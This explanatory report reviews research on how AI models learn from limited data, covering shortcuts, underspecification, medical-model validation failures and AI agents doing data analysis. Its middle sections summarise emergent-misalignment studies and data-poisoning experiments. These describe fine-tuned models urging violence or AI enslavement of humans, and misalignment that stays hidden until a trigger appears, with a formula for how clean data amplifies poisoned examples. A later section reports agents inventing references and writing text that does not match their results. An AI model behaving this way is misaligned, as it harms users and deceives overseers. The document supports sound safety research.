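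Forethought adds that to learn a highly specific job, an AI would have to shadow the one person who does it. Many companies may also refuse to share records that give them an advantage over competitors, though Forethought suggests that these companies could agree to train a model for their exclusive use. AI researchers would face another problem, because current models learned today's techniques from millions of human posts and programs, and no such material would exist for techniques that AI had just invented. Forethought expects these problems to slow progress without stopping it, and guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid improvement in AI software.

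### Tasks that leave no record

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI can't master most skills without practising them in the world. Most text about work describes it without recording how anyone did it. Programming is an exception, because the code is the work. Reed compares current training for other jobs to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Needing a thousand times less data doesn't help a learner when no record of the task exists.

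Reed also doubts that simulation can supply the missing practice. A developer without access to the real task can't tell whether a higher simulated score means greater skill. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a widely used test. Some information also depends on how customers, voters or opponents respond, so it doesn't exist until somebody acts.

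Patel adds that reinforcement learning works best when thousands of copies of an agent can attempt a task from the same starting point. A program can easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item on Amazon, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept practising the same purchase. Developers can build a copy of the website, but not of a court case or an election, which may take months or years to produce a result. Patel concludes that agents must learn the skills for tasks like these from little data. He describes an AI in late 2027 that works alongside someone for a week and, if the person approves, moves what it has learned into its weights.

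Forethought and Reed both expect developers to need data from real work, but they disagree about when. Forethought thinks developers could first produce the efficient learner inside a data centre and then collect the data in a few months. Reed argues that developers couldn't recognise a good general learner without varied real problems to test it on. His argument is most convincing for tasks such as launching a product, where the outcome depends on other people's reactions. It is weaker for expense claims, because the firm already has 8,000 of them on file and could record its accountants at work.

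### Sharing the cost of training

Inefficient training can still be profitable because, as Patel points out, a developer pays for it once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions. In a reply to Patel's essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares the focus on sample efficiency to spending a career correcting weaknesses instead of using strengths. He expects existing methods to produce extremely transformative models and suggests that human-like learning might take $100 trillion of research and development. Patel agrees that developers should keep scaling what works, but thinks poor sample efficiency shows what they still have to solve.

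Sharing the cost depends on many customers having the same task. Suppose teaching a model one skill costs $10 million. Over 100 million uses, that is 10 cents per use. If the skill is applying one firm's expenses policy and the firm has 8,000 claims, it is $1,250 per claim. Foody expects companies to reduce these costs by starting from an open model and training it further. That saves most of the computation, but somebody still has to provide examples of the firm's policy.

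### Observations that could settle the disagreements

| Disputed point | Positions | Useful observation |
|---|---|---|
| Does a gap remain after similar experience? | Byrnes: yes. Knoche: mostly no. | Give one general learner years of varied video, text and simulated play, then 30 hours of driving. |
| Could much larger models save more data than the scaling law implies? | Patel: no. Gwern: possibly. | Train a model with trillions of weights on 100 million words and give it the BabyLM tests. |
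| Does each new skill need hundreds of experts? | Patel: yes. Small fine-tuning experiments: not always. | Compare the expert hours that successive models need for skills of similar difficulty. |
| Will efficient learning transfer to real work? | Forethought: very likely. Reed: not without real practice. | Fix a method developed on code and mathematics, then count the attempts it needs in an unrelated job. |
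| Can recordings supply the missing data? | Forethought: for most jobs. Reed: only through slow, costly work in the real economy. | Record 1,000 people in one job, train a model on the result and compare it with human trainees. |
| Does inefficient training limit AI's usefulness? | Lambert: not enough to make it a priority. Patel: yes, for skills specific to one workplace. | Compare AI's progress on common tasks with its progress on equally difficult tasks that only one firm has. |

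If the general learner passed its driving test, that would answer Byrnes directly, but if it failed, Knoche could still say that the model was too small. Mercor's revenue can't settle the third question, because it would rise either if each skill needed more data or if developers taught more skills. The fairest test in the recording experiment would use work from after the recording ended. A model trained on accountants' work from February to May should prepare the December accounts, and its errors on them should be counted separately from its errors on routine claims.

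## Experiments on what narrow data teaches wrongly

### Twenty claims and three rules

Suppose the firm's policy is to refuse every claim from a supplier that isn't on its register. Before accountants refuse a claim, they circle the problem on the receipt in red, so the scans in the archive show the circle. The firm draws 20 of these claims at random to train a model:

| Claims | Supplier | Amount | Red circle | Decision |
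|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Registered | Under €100 | No | Approved |
| 9 | Unregistered | Over €100 | Yes | Refused |
| 1 | Registered | Over €100 | No | Approved |

A model could learn to refuse any claim with a red circle. This rule gets all 20 claims and every other claim in the archive right. But new claims reach the agent before an accountant has seen them, so they have no circles and the agent approves them all. The circle is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer only in the training data.

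"Refuse unregistered suppliers" also gets all 20 right, and no test on archived claims can distinguish the two rules. Researchers call it underspecification when many models fit the data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Chance may then determine which rule the training produces. A number called the random seed fixes the random numbers that a training program uses to set the starting weights and the order of the examples. One seed might lead to the circle rule and another to the supplier rule.

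Instability means the result changes with the seed or the sample. Only one of the 20 claims shows that the firm approves large amounts from registered suppliers. If such claims make up 5 per cent of the archive, a random sample of 20 has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of containing none. The rule "refuse claims over €100" then also fits the sample perfectly. With 50 claims, the chance falls to 8 per cent. More data from the archive therefore soon rules out the amount rule, but even all 8,000 claims can't rule out the circle.

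### The same training, fifty times

The standard demonstration of underspecification used a large dataset. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed. The copies classified an average of 75.9 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

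The team repeated the test with a larger model pretrained on 300 million images. Pretraining made the models much better on average, but they still didn't all behave alike. Thirty fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained weights averaged 55.5 per cent on pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. On photographs with altered contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller model, though the smaller model got only 9 per cent of these right, which left little room for variation.

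D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the shortcut is the best predictor in the archive. Their example of such a case is a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things the photographs didn't show, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on archived photographs. To fix such a model, its developer has to change the data. With pure underspecification, a model with the right rule would score just as well as one that uses the shortcut, so the developer can keep the data and choose a better model, provided that some test outside the archive can identify it.

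### What pretraining has improved

A pretrained model can start out biased towards the right feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes training a network to tell dogs from cats in pictures where the animal's colour was linked to its species. Starting from random weights, the network relied on colour. After pretraining on ImageNet, it relied more on species. The test favoured pretraining, because ImageNet already contains labelled dogs and cats.

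*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compared a pretrained network, fine-tuned on photographs of faces, with a generative classifier, which learns what the images in each class look like instead of only how to tell the classes apart. Pretraining helped the ordinary network, but the generative classifier was still more robust, even though it started from random weights and learned from 1.2 million fewer labelled images.

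A recent speech recognition experiment clearly shows underspecification in a pretrained model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. Every run started from identical weights, so the random seed could affect little more than the order of the recordings and which connections were temporarily switched off during training. On new LibriSpeech recordings, the highest and lowest word error rates were 0.04 points apart. On Common Voice, which contains recordings by volunteers, they were 8.57 points apart, and the run with the best LibriSpeech score had the highest error rate.

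The differences can also arise in pretraining. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model got 89 per cent of new problems of this kind right. On problems that mixed cities from the two groups, scores ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, although the models' pretraining losses differed by no more than 5 per cent. A separate version of the experiment supplied the cities' true coordinates, and the score on mixed problems rose from 17 to 90 per cent. The pretrained models had lacked a good map covering both groups of cities,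 and fine-tuning on the groups separately didn't give them one.

This is an artificial task, and ordinary language models may vary less. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained nine new copies of each of five small language models for *PolyPythias* and found that training was generally very consistent across random seeds, apart from a few outliers. But consistent training doesn't guarantee equal results after fine-tuning. Yang and Park trained a weak copy of Pythia-160M, a model from the same family, to match the internal representations of a strong copy. The weak copy then scored 40.3 per cent on unfamiliar two-step questions, against 25.6 per cent for a control.

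Models with equal accuracy can also disagree about individual cases. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), models with similar accuracy gave conflicting answers on up to about half of the cases in some tests. Two versions of the firm's agent could therefore make the same number of mistakes but refuse different employees' claims.

In-context learning avoids the randomness of training, but the order of the examples can still affect the results. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested five random orders of the same examples. As the number of examples grew, order mattered less for classification but more for reasoning. Adding more worked solutions to a prompt may therefore make a model's reasoning less dependable.

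Fine-tuning can add shortcuts even to a model that already follows instructions well. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) removed some of these afterwards by keeping only the largest components of the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. On a dataset of online comments, this made the accuracy gap between groups up to five times smaller and lowered overall accuracy by less than two points. They regard the evidence as preliminary, but the method needs no new data, which would suit a firm that has only 50 claims.

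### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning on narrow data can also change a model's behaviour on questions unrelated to the task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this emergent misalignment. They first reported it in February 2025, and *Nature* published an extended version in January 2026.

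Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. But on selected questions about other subjects, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended violence, and others stated that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent.

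Control experiments ruled out several simple explanations. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause broad misalignment, so programming exercises alone weren't the cause. Training a model to obey harmful requests made it more compliant but not broadly malicious. In the most informative control, the model learned from the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security, and the broad misalignment didn't appear. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer as well as from its content.

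Another experiment replaced the code with 14,927 number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil. The researchers removed that instruction from the training data. Fine-tuning on the numbers also caused misalignment, mostly when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. The team also found the effect in a pretrained model that hadn't had the later training that makes a model a helpful assistant, so that later training can't be the sole cause.

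These percentages don't show how often such a model would cause harm in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions likely to reveal the problem and had an AI model grade the answers. The effect is well established. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 datasets that researchers have reported to cause it, and for 30 of them there are good and bad answers to the same prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes tests in which changing only the format of the prompts, while keeping the content of the training data the same, changed how effectively the data caused misalignment.

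The effect can occur with far fewer than six thousand examples, which would be a large dataset for a small firm. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model with 7 billion weights on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. A random 5 per cent of the examples, or 295, had about the same effect. The choice of examples made a large difference, as one selection of 5 per cent led to a rate of 60 per cent and another to only 20. A single pass through 1 per cent, or 59 examples, had little effect, but when the team repeated the most influential 59 until the model had trained for as long as on the full set, most of the misalignment returned. A very small dataset can therefore still cause misalignment if the model trains on it many times.

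### Why it spreads, and what stops it

The leading explanation is that the model already has representations of malicious characters, and that the narrow data strengthen them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this feature artificially made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The team also produced misalignment by fine-tuning on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, while correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because reviewers are less likely to notice subtle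 errors.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in a million web documents of the kind used for pretraining (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). The closest matches included recurring stories about villains and domination, so the narrow dataset seems to bring out something the model learned earlier, much as 817 worked solutions can bring out mathematical ability. This helps explain how so few examples can have such a broad effect.

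According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a model can learn only to write insecure code, but it learns general misalignment because that solution is more stable and more efficient. Both solutions fit the training examples, so this is another case of underspecification, and the training procedure favours the worse solution. Experts surveyed before the results were published failed to predict them.

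Early results suggested that the effect was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues removed all measured misalignment from the insecure-code model by fine-tuning it on about 200 harmless examples. They also found that mixing in enough good data prevented misalignment, which appeared only when at least three quarters of the code examples were insecure.

Later tests showed that such remedies can hide the problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4 per cent, even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code. But when the researchers asked for answers written as Python code, as in the training data, the rate was 22.3 per cent with only 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture. Some misalignment remained even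 with 5 per cent insecure code.

The same pattern appeared in a model trained on recipes. One in five recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the poisonous recipes were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. Some misalignment also remained in coding contexts after further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations.

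*ContextLift* (2026) treats this as a shortcut. In the mixed data, good behaviour appears with ordinary prompts and bad behaviour with prompts that resemble the narrow task, so the model learns to use the context as a cue. The remedy is to add copies of the safety examples with contexts taken from the narrow data, which breaks the link. Plain duplicates of the safety examples left misalignment rates of 22, 40 and 59 per cent on cued prompts for three datasets. Copies with contexts from everyday conversations reduced these to 6, 15 and 22 per cent, and contexts from the fine-tuning data reduced them further. The model still gave bad advice on the subjects it had learned to give bad advice about, so the method limits the spread of bad behaviour but doesn't correct the original data.

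Another defence penalises the model for moving too far from its original answers. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), this penalty also prevented a model from learning some harmless algebra tasks that used operators in unusual ways. A firm could have the same difficulty training a model on an unusual expenses policy, because the penalty applies to both harmful and wanted changes.

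### One wrong label, and a few planted ones

One wrong label among 50 claims is 2 per cent of the data, while one among 8,000 is about 0.01 per cent. The damage depends on which claim is mislabelled. The 20 claims at the start of this section include a single large claim from a registered supplier. If someone had mistakenly recorded it as refused, "Refuse claims over €100" would get all 20 right and the firm's real policy only 19, so the wrong rule would look better. A sample of 1,000 claims would include about 50 large claims from registered suppliers. If one of those were mislabelled, the real policy would disagree with one label and the amount rule with 49.

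Errors do less harm when the examples only have to bring out an existing skill. Almost half of the worked solutions in the s1 dataset were wrong, yet the model trained on them still improved at mathematics. But the firm's model can learn the firm's own rules only from the firm's examples, so nothing in its pretraining would correct an error in them.

A larger dataset reduces the effect of accidental errors because it contains more correct examples of the same kind, but deliberately planted examples can remain effective. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added documents to pretraining data that taught models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. A few hundred documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much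 clean text as the smallest. The number of bad examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning. If the chosen phrase appears only in the planted examples, nothing in the rest of the data contradicts them, however large the dataset is.

Clean data can make poisoned examples more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up another's tendencies from such data if both started from the same weights. A copy of the model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model replied in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

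The team found similar effects in other settings. In one, the poisoned examples were bird names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use, and the model began to answer like someone from the 19th century. In another, an image classifier saw digits with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", and the test was whether the patch also made it misread other digits. The last used answers that cheat on a task, given under an instruction that allowed cheating:

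| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | With matching clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misreads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

Underspecification may explain this. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a number sequence always occur together, so the model could link German to either. It tends to link German to the task, the more prominent feature, and the effect doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or any tendency towards German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The large claim from a registered supplier rules out the amount rule in the same way, but here the remaining rule is the harmful one.

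Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple statistical model, in which the share of the behaviour that appears after the trigger is

1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples gives 76 per cent. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), they make no difference. The formula reproduces the general pattern but not every result. For example, one model learned the German trigger from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

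The language experiments used two small models and purpose-built data, so they don't show how often this happens by accident. But they do undermine the natural precaution of testing new training data on its own. A firm that buys extra examples might fine-tune a model on them alone, find nothing wrong, and then add them to its own claims. The combined data could still teach the model something that neither part taught it separately.

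### Size against diversity

Large datasets are usually also more diverse, so comparing a small set with a large one doesn't separate the effect of size from that of diversity. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) varied them separately, using 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 fine-tuning examples at different levels of diversity. At these sizes, all far above 50 examples, larger sets generally produced better models, but greater diversity narrowed the gap between larger and smaller sets. In the robot experiments, diversity helped a network about as much as size did.

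The evidence suggests, but doesn't establish, that more diverse data makes results more stable across random seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues went from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, the differences between seeds in how well the model served different groups of speakers grew by a factor of 1.37. Going to 960 hours, which added recordings that were less clean, reduced these differences on most measures. A test that changed the mixture of recordings but not their number also favoured variety, but with six runs the result wasn't statistically significant. Going through the same 460 hours three times increased the differences again.

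The digit experiment more cleanly separates the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its content. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled copies of the poisoned digits, without the patch, raised the error from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled examples of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2 per cent. Both additions were the same size, so the difference came entirely from what the examples showed.

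The largest datasets also contain shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 misleading patterns in questions about real images and tested 15 large models that process pictures and text. Even the best often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples made a model less likely to rely on misleading patterns it hadn't trained on, but reduced its overall performance, perhaps because the shortcuts often give the right answer.

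The firm's red circles are a shortcut of this kind. Scanning another 8,000 marked receipts would leave the circle as good a predictor as before. Using clean copies of the nine refused receipts would remove the circles from the 20 claims at almost no cost, but only someone who had noticed the circles would think to do it.

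## Recorded failures in medicine and research

### COVID-19 in chest scans

In 2020, hundreds of research teams trained models to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans, or to predict how ill a patient would become. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for every such paper from the first nine months of that year. They found 2,212 papers, kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts, and kept 319 of those after reading them in full. Only 61 then passed a check of their methods and documentation (62 in the 2021 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*). They judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

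Poor documentation accounted for many of the rejections. In 61 per cent of the rejected deep-learning papers, the researchers hadn't properly explained how they chose their final model. The papers that passed often relied on small datasets. Of 32 diagnostic models with clear image counts, 19 were trained on fewer than 2,000 images, and only 6 were tested on more than 1,000. Reported accuracies for the X-ray models still ranged from 88 to 99 per cent.

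The choice of patients created a high risk of bias in 45 of the 61 studies. The University of Cambridge, which led the review, gives the example of training sets whose COVID-19 images came from adults and whose other images came from children. A model could do well on such data by telling adults from children, a shortcut like relying on the red circles on the firm's receipts.

External validation, which tests a model on data from a different source than its training data, is more likely to expose such a shortcut than a test on images from the same source. Only 13 of the 61 studies reported external validation, and one of those had tested its model on its training data. The researchers hadn't realised that the public collection they tested on already contained both of the collections they had trained on.

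A system can detect far fewer cases when it is tested on external data. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting COVID-19 Pneumonia on Chest Imaging*, a later review, covers a 2021 system of ten neural networks that detected 97 to 98 per cent of COVID-19 cases in images from one hospital, but only 80 to 82 per cent in a multinational collection.

### Whether practice has changed

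Recent reviews of other medical models describe similar problems. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* covers 61 studies, of which only two tested their model on data from another institution or region. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* screened 318 records, excluded 211 for lacking external validation, and included the six studies that met all its criteria. External tests are more common in some fields. *Risk prediction models for enteral nutrition feeding intolerance in critically ill patients* counts 36 externally validated models out of 115, although it combines eight reviews and may count some models more than once.

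Small samples also remain common. *Prediction Models for Acute Kidney Injury in Stroke Patients* includes studies with as few as 100 patients. In *Risk prediction models for sarcopenia in elderly people*, 17 of 29 studies had too few patients with sarcopenia, the loss of muscle in old age, for the number of variables they considered.

Both of these reviews rated every study at high risk of bias. This means that the studies can't be relied on to show how good their models are, though the models may still work. Reviewers usually apply a checklist called PROBAST, and *Risk of bias in machine learning and statistical models* explains that a high rating in any one of the checklist's four areas makes the overall rating high. According to *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, the lack of an external test can by itself lead to a high rating, so that review reports bias and external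 testing separately.

These reviews cover different diseases and often many years of research, so they can't be used to measure a trend since 2020. But they show that the weaknesses of the COVID-19 models weren't just a result of haste in an emergency.

### Why small studies report high accuracy

A model trained on less data should perform worse, so very high accuracy in a small study is a reason to check how the researchers tested the model.

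If a model is right for 80 per cent of patients in the long run and a team tests it on 50 of them, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times this, or about 11 points either way, so the team could easily measure anything from 69 to 91 per cent. With 1,000 test patients the margin is 2.5 points, and a margin of one point requires about 6,100 patients.

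Chance lowers a score about as often as it raises one, but selective publication favours the high scores and so makes small studies look good. The model in this example has about a 5 per cent chance of scoring 90 per cent or more on 50 patients. If 20 teams each test an equally good model on different patients, the chance that at least one gets such a score is about 63 per cent. If only that team publishes, readers will see only the high score. With 1,000 test patients per team, a score of 90 per cent would be almost impossible. Picking the best of many versions on one test set, as Pioneer Agent did, inflates the reported score in a similar way.

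Researchers often leave out the information readers need to notice this. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined 347 papers and found that unsupported claims to outperform other methods were common. Many papers put the highest average score in bold without giving a measure of uncertainty. Planning a large enough study is also difficult because machine learning, unlike traditional statistics, has no established method for calculating the necessary sample size (*Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*).

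### Test information in the training data

Leakage can inflate scores far more than chance. It occurs when the way researchers collect, divide or process their data gives a model information that it won't have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types, which fall into three groups:

- The training and test data aren't properly separated. For example, the same patient's scan may appear in both.
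- The model uses a feature it shouldn't have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test cases differ from those the researchers make claims about. A study of autism diagnosis left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose.

Some types of error do more damage in small datasets. Suppose researchers record 1,000 yes-or-no features for 50 patients, and none of the features has anything to do with the disease. By chance, about three will match the diagnosis in at least 35 patients (70 per cent). If the researchers pick those three using all 50 patients and only then set some aside for testing, the features will probably seem to work on the test patients too. In a sample of 1,000 patients, a useless feature has practically no chance of matching 70 per cent of diagnoses.

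*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured a related effect in target encoding, which replaces a category with its average outcome. For example, the firm might replace each supplier's name with the share of that supplier's claims it has refused. If it calculates the shares before setting aside test claims, the share for a supplier with only one claim shows whether that claim was refused. For a supplier with 200 claims, one test claim hardly affects the share. The experiment used a category that carried no information, and the false improvement grew as the number of examples per category fell.

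Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields. All 22 found leakage, and together they identified errors in 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. In the 20 reviews that state how many papers they examined, 560 of 1,014 papers were affected, or 55 per cent, with a range from 15 to 100 per cent. This isn't an estimate for science as a whole, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. But most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they will have missed some leakage.

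Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can change a conclusion. Four papers had reported that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two others reused a dataset with values already filled in, and the fourth included features that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models were no longer substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four papers.

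### Harm, failed tests and risk

AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* reports that in 2023 critics discovered leakage in a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature*, which other papers had already cited more than 600 times. The A-Lab's mistaken claims of success took more than two years to correct.

The clearest evidence involving patients is a failed validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an independent test at a large academic hospital, where the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, meaning it had a 63 per cent chance of giving a random patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The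 test doesn't establish how many patients were harmed, because doctors may have recognised sepsis without an alert.

Most of the models in these reviews present only a plausible risk. The reviewers assessed papers, not patients' records, so they couldn't tell whether a model had caused anyone to be treated wrongly. They also missed unpublished successes and failures, such as a poor model that a hospital quietly abandoned, so their reviews can't show what share of small-data models fail in use.

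### An AI-assisted study of unfamiliar data

AI agents can now carry out a whole data analysis, from choosing the question to writing the paper. The evidence on their mistakes comes mainly from experiments, so it is also evidence of risk more than of actual harm.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, June 2026) compared two ways of organising social-science research with the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the unconstrained version, agents wrote their own code to prepare and analyse the data and moved between stages without human approval. In the constrained version, the model proposed questions and interpreted results, fixed programs handled the data, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication.

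Each version ran 25 times on each of four datasets. Three experts judged whether the data could answer the question, whether the causal reasoning was credible, and whether the text matched the results. A run failed if its final output had a critical defect. The researchers used the number of search results in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, as a rough measure of how familiar the model was likely to be with each dataset.

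| Dataset | PubMed results | Failures, unconstrained | Failures, constrained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% | 52 points |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% | 56 points |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% | 44 points |
| Population registers from Liaoning, about 1749–1909 | 2 | 88% | 16% | 72 points |

The gap was widest for the least-known dataset, as the researchers had predicted. But the other three don't follow the pattern, since the retirement survey has far fewer search results than UK Biobank but a smaller gap. In the unconstrained version, there were 22 failures with the registers and 16 with UK Biobank. If the true failure rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten.

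PubMed is also a poor guide to what was in the model's training data. Historians publish much of their work elsewhere, and nobody outside the developer knows how much of it the model was trained on. The registers also use unusual variables and conventions, which could make them harder to analyse even for a model trained on texts about them. The types of failure are another reason for caution. Of the 72 failed unconstrained runs, the experts attributed 21 mainly to invented references or facts and 18 to text that didn't match the results. Only 18 failed mainly because the data couldn't answer the question or were processed incorrectly.

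The overall benefit of the constraints is much clearer, with failures falling from 72 to 16 per cent. Part of this drop comes from the definition of failure, which excluded studies that the human reviewer refused to publish. The causal reasoning was inadequate in 35 of the 100 constrained runs, more than twice the number of recorded failures. Blocking bad studies is still useful, but it doesn't improve the research itself. In a smaller experiment with 20 runs per version, 20 per cent failed with both safeguards, 35 per cent without human approval, 45 per cent without the fixed programs and 70 per cent without either.

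### Recall in place of analysis

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, tested familiarity more directly by changing the names in a dataset. They asked language models to correct errors in a table of films, where some entries had a range of years instead of a single year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the right year 91 per cent of the time for real films. When the researchers replaced the names with invented ones made of English words and left the year ranges unchanged, it was right only 18 per cent of the time. Always choosing the middle year, a rule the instructions didn't mention, would have been right for 167 of the 190 films, or 88 per cent. The model had evidently been relying on what it knew about the films.

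Such knowledge can also lead models to damage correct data. In another test, the researchers assigned different directors to well-known films and treated these as the correct entries. Under the standard instructions, four commercial models changed 68 to 100 per cent of these entries back to the real directors. When told to rely on the evidence in the table, they still changed up to 40 per cent. An agent might similarly "correct" the firm's unusual budget codes to the ones most companies use.

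Recall can also inflate test scores. *DSGym* (2026) reports that agents could answer many data-analysis questions without the data files. Withholding the files lowered performance by only 40.5 per cent on one widely used set of questions and 44.4 per cent on another. A firm that picks an agent by such scores may learn little about how it will handle private records.

### Defects that agents miss

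In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) planted defects in real biological datasets and mixed in sound datasets. Across eight models, agents got a perfect score on 60.8 per cent of the data-checking tasks and 34.2 per cent of the analysis-checking tasks. These figures include an old model, GPT-4.1, that did much worse than the others. GPT-6 Astra averaged 86 out of 100 on the data tasks and 77 on the analysis tasks. Agents lost marks for rejecting sound data as well as for missing defects. In one analysis task, a program's default setting breaks up the broad regions of DNA it is supposed to find, but the program runs normally and its output looks complete.

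In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) had agents convert recordings from eight studies of mouse brains into a common format. Only 11 of the first 48 runs passed every automatic check, although some of the failures were harmless, such as using seconds where the reference solution used minutes. An agent could also score well despite making an error. One agent averaged the recordings over such long intervals that much of the change in brain activity disappeared, and this made the final predictions more accurate than those from the human reference solution.

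Asking another agent to check the work didn't solve the problem. Without a reference solution, a Claude-based judge flagged 45 of the 159 decisions that a human expert had marked as faulty or doubtful, and a Codex-based judge flagged 89. A second human expert flagged 95, so some of the disagreement is a matter of judgement. Newer models and better instructions raised the average quality of the conversions to 91 per cent, but some runs still contained errors.

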